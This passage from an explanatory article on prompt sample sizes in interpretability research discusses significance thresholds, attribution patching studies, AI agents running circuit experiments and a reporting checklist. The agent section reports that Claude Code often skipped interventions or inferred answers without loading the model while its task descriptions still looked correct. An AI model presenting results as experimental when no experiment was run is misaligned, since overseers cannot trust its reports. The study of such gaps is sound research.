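| Steering | 10 to 20 pairs | 50 to 100 pairs |
| Probing | 500 | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Visualising activations | 100 | 500 to 1,000 |

The table has no row for activation patching. In a companion tutorial, Northeastern University says that interpretability experiments often need hundreds or thousands of examples. It advises generating at least 500 and keeping the best 200 or more.

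The course also gives a rule of thumb that differences below 2 to 3 points are often not significant on benchmarks of typical size. This fits 1,000 prompts, where two conditions that disagree on 20% of the prompts must differ by about 2.8 points to be significantly different. With the recommended minimum of 100 prompts, they must differ by about 9 points. The minimum for steering is also risky if the researcher wants to use the same pairs to measure anything, as Messenger's safety test with 16 pairs showed.

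Many people learn activation patching from the TransformerLens notebook, which uses eight prompts. Nanda comments that "ideally you'd have way more". Eight prompts suit a demonstration that has to run in seconds, but readers who copy the code will also copy the sample size.

Studies of attribution patching have used from one prompt pair to a few hundred. Kramár and colleagues ran many of their experiments on single pairs, because the exact effects needed for comparison took so much compute, and used 120 pairs for a version of the indirect object task. Zhang and Wang used 35 to 280 prompts per task. They found that their estimate of how much a correction reduces the error stabilized after 10 to 15 prompts. That estimate averages over many components as well as prompts, so estimating the effect of a single head may require a much larger sample.

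### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now write the prompts, run the patches and interpret the results. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and 20 prompts for each task. The agent could write further prompts and choose its own experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, only some of which were patches, so each explanation was based on few interventions.

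The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a model that received a fixed set of results from ten prompts and ran no experiments. Results also varied widely between runs. Claude could list the heads of the indirect object circuit and their roles from memory, so a match on that task is weak evidence of good research. But the explanations depended partly on the experimental data, since accuracy fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues replaced more than 70% of the experimental signal with noise.

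*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small models with known circuits. The agents received five examples of each task. The stronger agents usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors.

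When Claude Code worked on 31 tasks without a prescribed procedure, it intervened on the model in only 15. In 12 it only observed the model, and in 4 it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model. It explained the components less well than an agent that had to test each hypothesis, but it described the overall task correctly just as often (77% for both), so a correct description doesn't prove that an agent ran an experiment.

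Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that repeated testing produced better explanations of a model's features than a single step did. Their agents proposed competing explanations and wrote prompts to tell them apart.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used, so the error rates are probably out of date. The statistical problem will remain with better agents. Agents make prompts and templates easy to write, which removes one reason for small samples. But they can also try hundreds of hypotheses overnight, and a result selected from hundreds needs a stricter threshold or a test on fresh prompts.

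### What a small study should report

A study with few prompts can be useful if readers can tell what it covers. It should report:

- the number of pairs, templates and models, how the researcher made or chose the prompts, and how many they discarded and why;
- the direction of patching, the kind of corruption, the score, and whether averaging came before or after division;
- the effect on every pair, in a plot or a file, along with the average;
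- an interval that treats prompts from one template as related, or a plain statement that the result describes only the prompts tested;
- how many components, layers, scores and wordings the researcher tried, including those that led nowhere;
- which prompts served to find the result and which to test it;
- for a gradient screen, the length of the shortlist and how well the estimates agreed with exact patches;
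- for a null result, the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected;
- whether the number of prompts was fixed in advance, and if not, the stopping rule or confidence sequence;
- for work by an AI agent, the code and the log, including the failed and unfinished experiments.
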